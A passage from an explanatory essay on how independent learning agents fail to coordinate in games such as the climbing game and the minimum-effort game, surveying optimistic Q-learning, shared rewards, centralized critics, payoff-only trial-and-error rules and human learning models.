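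Researchers have long studied this failure in two small games that Claus and Boutilier introduced in 1998, the penalty game and the climbing game. In a version of the penalty game worked through in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), two independent Q-learners settle on an outcome worth 4 when they could have earned 10. *QSIM* (2026) uses these payoffs for the climbing game, in which both agents receive the same amount:

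| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Agent 1: B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Agent 1: C | 11 | −30 | 0 |

Against a random partner, Agent 1 does best on average with A and Agent 2 with C, a combination that gives a reward of 5. Once Agent 1 reliably chooses A, Agent 2 can earn 6 by switching to B. Agent 1 can then earn 7 by also switching to B. They stay there because earning 11 requires both to switch at once, and if only one makes that switch, both lose 30.

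### Giving less weight to failures

One remedy is to make learners optimistic. Zhang and colleagues trace this approach to distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller proposed in 2000. In a game with fixed payoffs, an optimistic learner can store the best payoff each action has brought. When six agents choose between 1 and 7 at random, all of them choose 7 about once in 64 rounds. All six then receive $1.65 and come to prefer 7 at the same time.

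Rounds in which every agent happens to choose the highest effort become rarer as the number of agents or effort levels grows. Fifteen agents with two efforts would need about 33,000 rounds on average to reach one, and six agents with seven efforts about 118,000. An agent that never discards its best past payoff is also slow to adjust when payoffs fall. If one agent breaks down and keeps choosing 1, the other five will keep choosing 7 and earn 15 cents a round.

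Later methods are less extreme. Lenient learners, which Panait, Sullivan and Luke introduced in 2006, give low payoffs little weight early in training and more later. Hysteretic Q-learning, from 2007, uses a smaller learning rate when a payoff is below the agent's current estimate than when it is above. If the smaller rate is a tenth of the larger one and each partner has an 80% chance of choosing effort 7, the agent's estimate for effort 7 settles at about $1.39 instead of $0.64. With random partners it settles at $0.52, which is still less than effort 1 pays. For the agent to prefer effort 7 from the start, the smaller rate would have to be about 1/21 of the larger one.

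Zhang and colleagues replace these rules of thumb with a single measure of value that favors actions with a chance of a high payoff:

value = (1/s) · ln(average of e^(s · payoff)),

where a larger s means more optimism, and the value approaches the ordinary average as s approaches zero. With s = 4, effort 7 is worth about $0.80 even against five random partners, which is just enough to beat effort 1.

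In the first test of the method, two agents shared a small grid where one meeting point gave a higher reward but carried a penalty if either agent strayed. Ordinary learners gathered at the safer point and optimistic learners at the one with the higher reward. However, the values in this test were calculated exactly rather than estimated from trials. In a second test, two agents learned from trials to balance a ball on a table. The best optimistic version scored 169.2 and ordinary independent learning scored 167.1. With ten runs of each, the difference could easily be chance.

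Optimistic learners resemble the human leaders who kept choosing high effort after a failed round. But with full feedback, those leaders could see whether others were trying too, while an optimistic learner keeps choosing high effort whether or not others do.

### Crediting the right agent

Agents that share a reward have more reason to choose high effort. Suppose each of six agents receives the sum of all six payoffs. An agent that switches from 1 to 7 lowers this total by $0.60 if anyone else chooses 1, but raises it by $8.40 if all five others choose 7. Switching therefore raises its expected reward if the chance that all five choose 7 is above about 7%, compared with 40% when each agent receives only its own payoff. If the other five choose independently, each must choose 7 about 58% of the time to reach the 7% threshold, and about 83% of the time to reach the 40% threshold.

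The shared reward is also noisier, because it changes with every agent's choice. When the others choose at random, an agent that switches to 7 lowers the total by 32 cents on average, while the others' choices alone typically move it by about 67 cents. Oroojlooy and Hajinezhad note that agents that cannot tell what they contributed may become "lazy" and leave the work to others.

A simple correction is to subtract what the team would have earned if the agent had chosen effort 1. The agent's reward is then zero for effort 1, and either −$0.60 or +$8.40 for effort 7. This reduces the noise, but effort 7 still averages −$0.32 when partners explore by choosing at random. The agent therefore still learns to prefer effort 1, probably faster because there is less noise.

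Sunehag and colleagues (2018) and Rashid and colleagues (2018) developed value factorization, which learns how to divide the team's reward without information about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. The simplest version assumes that the team's value is the sum of each agent's contribution. This suits tasks where efforts add up, but not a game where high effort is worthless until everyone chooses it. If the sum were fitted to random play, it would value each agent's switch to 7 at its average effect, which is again −$0.32.

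Agents may also need to take on different roles, as in Group Binary Search. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) tested agents that could not observe one another's rewards in a game called Escape Room, where a set number of agents must pull a lever. The group could finish in one step only if exactly that number pulled. With five agents and three needed, each agent pulled in the first step 35% of the time, and exactly three pulled in 18% of cases, the same share that independent choices would give. The agents had learned how often to pull, but not which of them should pull. Even if they all pulled at the best common rate, 60%, independent agents would get the number right only 35% of the time.

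### Training with access to everyone's actions

Another approach gives the learning program more information during training than the agents will have afterwards. In the method that Lowe and colleagues published in 2017, the part of the program that estimates the value of actions, called the critic, receives every agent's action as input. It can learn separately that effort 7 pays $1.65 when everyone chooses it and $0.15 otherwise, so a failed round no longer lowers its estimate for a successful one.

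This resembles full feedback for people, but an agent that chooses alone still has to average over what the others are likely to choose. If each of the others has an 80% chance of choosing 7, the average payoff is $0.64, as before. The extra knowledge solves the problem only if the program uses it to change all the agents' choices together. In the penalty game, a central controller that picks both agents' actions reaches the outcome worth 10 immediately.

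Learning about joint actions takes many more trials than learning about individual ones. Six agents with seven effort levels each have 117,649 possible combinations, while each agent alone has only seven choices. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) found evidence of this in simulated predators hunting prey on a grid. Acting on the best joint action they had learned helped the predators on a five-by-five grid with faster prey, but slowed them down on an eight-by-eight grid, probably because they had already tried most of the combinations only on the small grid.

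### What payoff-only rules can achieve

The failure of ordinary Q-learners does not mean that coordination is impossible for agents that see only their own payoffs. Pradelski and Young (2010), in *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems*, designed a rule for such agents that favors efficient equilibria in a broad class of games. Each agent remembers a usual action, the payoff it expects from that action, and a mood:

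- A content agent repeats its usual action but experiments with a small probability ε. It may adopt the new action if it pays more.
- If its payoff changes when it has not experimented, the agent becomes watchful or hopeful and waits another round.
- If its payoff stays below what it expects for a second round, it becomes discontent and tries actions at random. It is more likely to settle on an action that pays well.

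Discontent agents disturb other agents' payoffs and make them discontent too. The whole group then searches until everyone settles again.

Pradelski and Young proved that, as ε approaches zero, the group spends nearly all its time in the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. In the games the proof covers, every equilibrium is about equally hard to leave, but discontent agents settle most readily on the best one. The proof requires every agent to follow the rule, the game to have an equilibrium in which no agent randomizes, and the probabilities of settling to stay within certain limits. The game must also be interdependent, meaning that whatever everyone is currently choosing, any subgroup can change at least one outsider's payoff by changing its own actions.

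The minimum-effort game fails this last condition. When all six agents choose 1, five of them can switch to 7 without changing the sixth agent's payoff. Discontent therefore cannot spread, and the group can leave effort 1 only if all six experiment in the same round. With ε at 1% and two efforts to choose from, the chance of that in any given round is one in a trillion. To upset a group at effort 7, one agent has to experiment with effort 1 in two successive rounds, and each agent has about a one in 10,000 chance of doing so. The rule should therefore keep the six agents at effort 1 for nearly all of a long game.

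Rewarding each agent with the sum of all six payoffs would change this. An agent that tries 7 while the others choose 1 would lower everyone's reward by 60 cents, so the others would notice and might start searching. The game would then be interdependent, and the theorem would favor effort 7. With two efforts, the number of agents who chose 7 can be calculated from the shared reward, so this single number can carry as much information as the anonymous distribution of choices shown to people. However, the agents have no payoff table with which to do the calculation.

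The rule can still be extremely slow. In an example from Pradelski and Young, two players can settle on an equilibrium that pays each of them 50 or a safer one that pays 40. With their settings and an ε of one in a thousand, discontent players are only about 15% more likely to settle directly on the better equilibrium than on the safer one. For the better equilibrium to be ten times as likely as the safer one, ε would have to fall to about 10⁻⁵⁰. Other settings that satisfy the theorem could raise the required ε to about 10⁻⁸, but the players would then leave the worse equilibrium only about once in 10¹⁶ rounds. Pradelski and Young suggest that more frequent experiments might work much faster in some games, but leave the question open.

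Taupin, Leturc and Le Martret (2025), in *Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games*, speed up part of the learning process by telling agents the highest possible payoff, so that they stop experimenting once they receive it. When payoffs vary at random, however, their agents must repeat each action for many rounds to estimate its payoff. More generally, *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) explains that how quickly players can reach an equilibrium without knowing each other's payoffs is limited by how much information they would have to exchange to find it directly.

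One faulty agent can also undo the theory's guarantees. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) studied a related payoff-only rule that Marden, Young and Pao proposed in 2011. If one player chooses at random, the others stay discontent, and in the long run the group plays every combination of actions equally often. Six agents with a shared reward and two effort levels would then all choose 7 in only one round out of 64. A player who always repeats one action can also lead the rest to a poor outcome. Shah and Marden proved that no payoff-only rule withstands such players in every interdependent game, and that a self-interested player can sometimes gain by switching to a different rule.

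How agents use feedback can matter more than how much of it they get, so seeing other agents' actions does not necessarily lead to better results. *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* (Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos, 2026) studies agents that see their neighbors' choices in a stag hunt and usually choose the best response. More links made the agents more likely to all choose the same action, but when they rarely make errors, they favor the safer equilibrium even if the other has a higher payoff. *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić, 2026) proves that its learners, which receive only aggregate information from a coordinator, reach the equilibrium with the highest potential. For six players with the payoffs used here, that equilibrium is effort 1, as in Goeree and Holt's rule.

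### Learning from a few past observations

The effect of feedback also depends on how much of it a player remembers. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2025) models a large population whose members play in random groups. The players know the payoffs and choose between low and high effort. Each new player looks at a few past observations, assumes they are typical and chooses the effort that would give the highest payoff. The observations are group minimums in one version of the model and single opponents' actions in the other.

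Suppose nearly everyone chooses high effort, and one of a player's observations is low. With groups of six and the usual 40% threshold, high effort survives a few low choices in these cases:

| Observations per player | Past minimums | Single opponents' actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Low choices neither spread nor die out |
| 2 to 5 | Yes | No |
| 6 or more | Yes | Yes |

A player who has seen two group minimums, one of them low, expects a group to succeed half the time, which is enough to justify high effort. If the player instead sees two individual choices, one of them low, and treats opponents' choices as independent, they expect each of five opponents to choose high effort half the time, and all five to do so only 3% of the time. Individual choices are therefore a worse guide than minimums for players with short memories who assume independence.

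Low effort is stable in both versions as long as some players use more than one observation, so neither kind of feedback raises effort in a population that has already settled at the lowest level. Arigapudi and colleagues also found that a mixture of short and long memories can keep some players at each effort level indefinitely. Other players' low choices then persist, whereas in Crawford's model they are temporary errors that die out.

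### Human learning rules and the missing followers

Economists have used similar rules to describe how people learn. In reinforcement learning, people repeat choices that have paid well. In belief learning, they use others' past choices to predict what those players will do next, then choose the best response. Experience-weighted attraction, which Camerer and Ho introduced in 1999, combines the two. It gives each option an attraction, and players choose options with higher attractions more often. After each round, the model updates the attraction A of every option:

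new A = (φ · old N · old A + w · payoff) / new N.

Here N measures accumulated experience and φ controls how fast old results fade. For the option a player chose, w is 1 and the payoff is what the player earned. For each other option, w is a number δ between 0 and 1 and the payoff is what the player would have earned by choosing it, given what everyone else did. At δ = 0 the rule is a form of reinforcement learning, and at δ = 1, with suitable settings for experience, it is belief learning.

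Brandts and Cooper applied variants of this model to their earlier experiment on recovering from low effort. Real laggards had raised their effort to follow the leaders, but simulated laggards kept theirs low until the leaders reduced their own. They concluded that technical details of how they had fitted the model could not explain this failure.

The agents' payoffs suggest why this happens. Suppose that, with the higher bonus, two members of a group of four choose 40 hours and two choose 0. Each of the laggards, who chose 0, earns 200 points. If one laggard had chosen 40 instead, that agent would have earned 0, because the other laggard would still have kept the minimum at 0. Low effort therefore becomes more attractive to the laggards in the model at any value of δ. The leaders, who chose 40, would also have earned more by choosing 0, so they learn to stop choosing 40.

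If there is only one laggard and the other three choose 40, the laggard would have earned 400 by joining them, and a δ above one half gives that option a larger boost than the laggard's actual choice. With two laggards, each has to expect the other to respond to the leaders too. People can form that expectation, but a model based only on past payoffs has no way to represent it.

This gap is even larger for independent Q-learners. A laggard's payoff does not change when the others move up, so it has no signal to follow. Optimism makes leaders more persistent, but a laggard still has to try 7 while the others are choosing it to discover the higher payoff. Under Pradelski and Young's rule with a shared reward, a laggard can detect a change, but it responds by searching at random rather than moving toward the leaders.

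Learners whose critics use every agent's actions as input can estimate the payoff that a single agent misses by choosing less effort than the others. When two agents lag behind, these learners can fail in the same way as experience-weighted attraction if they evaluate each agent's action while holding the others' actions fixed.

Language-model agents that adapt in context need not have this gap, because they can respond to others' choices before being rewarded for doing so. The small model that Ilami and Heydari tested moved toward the choices it could see, including high ones. Reinforcement learning could also teach an agent to follow, if its policy takes the group's recent choices as input and its training counts rewards from later rounds. In the six-player game, an agent that moves up too early loses 60 cents in that round but gains 90 cents in every round after the rest catch up. To learn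 this, it would have to train with leaders that keep making high choices long enough for following to increase its total reward, and a group of independent learners that start from random choices is unlikely to include such leaders.
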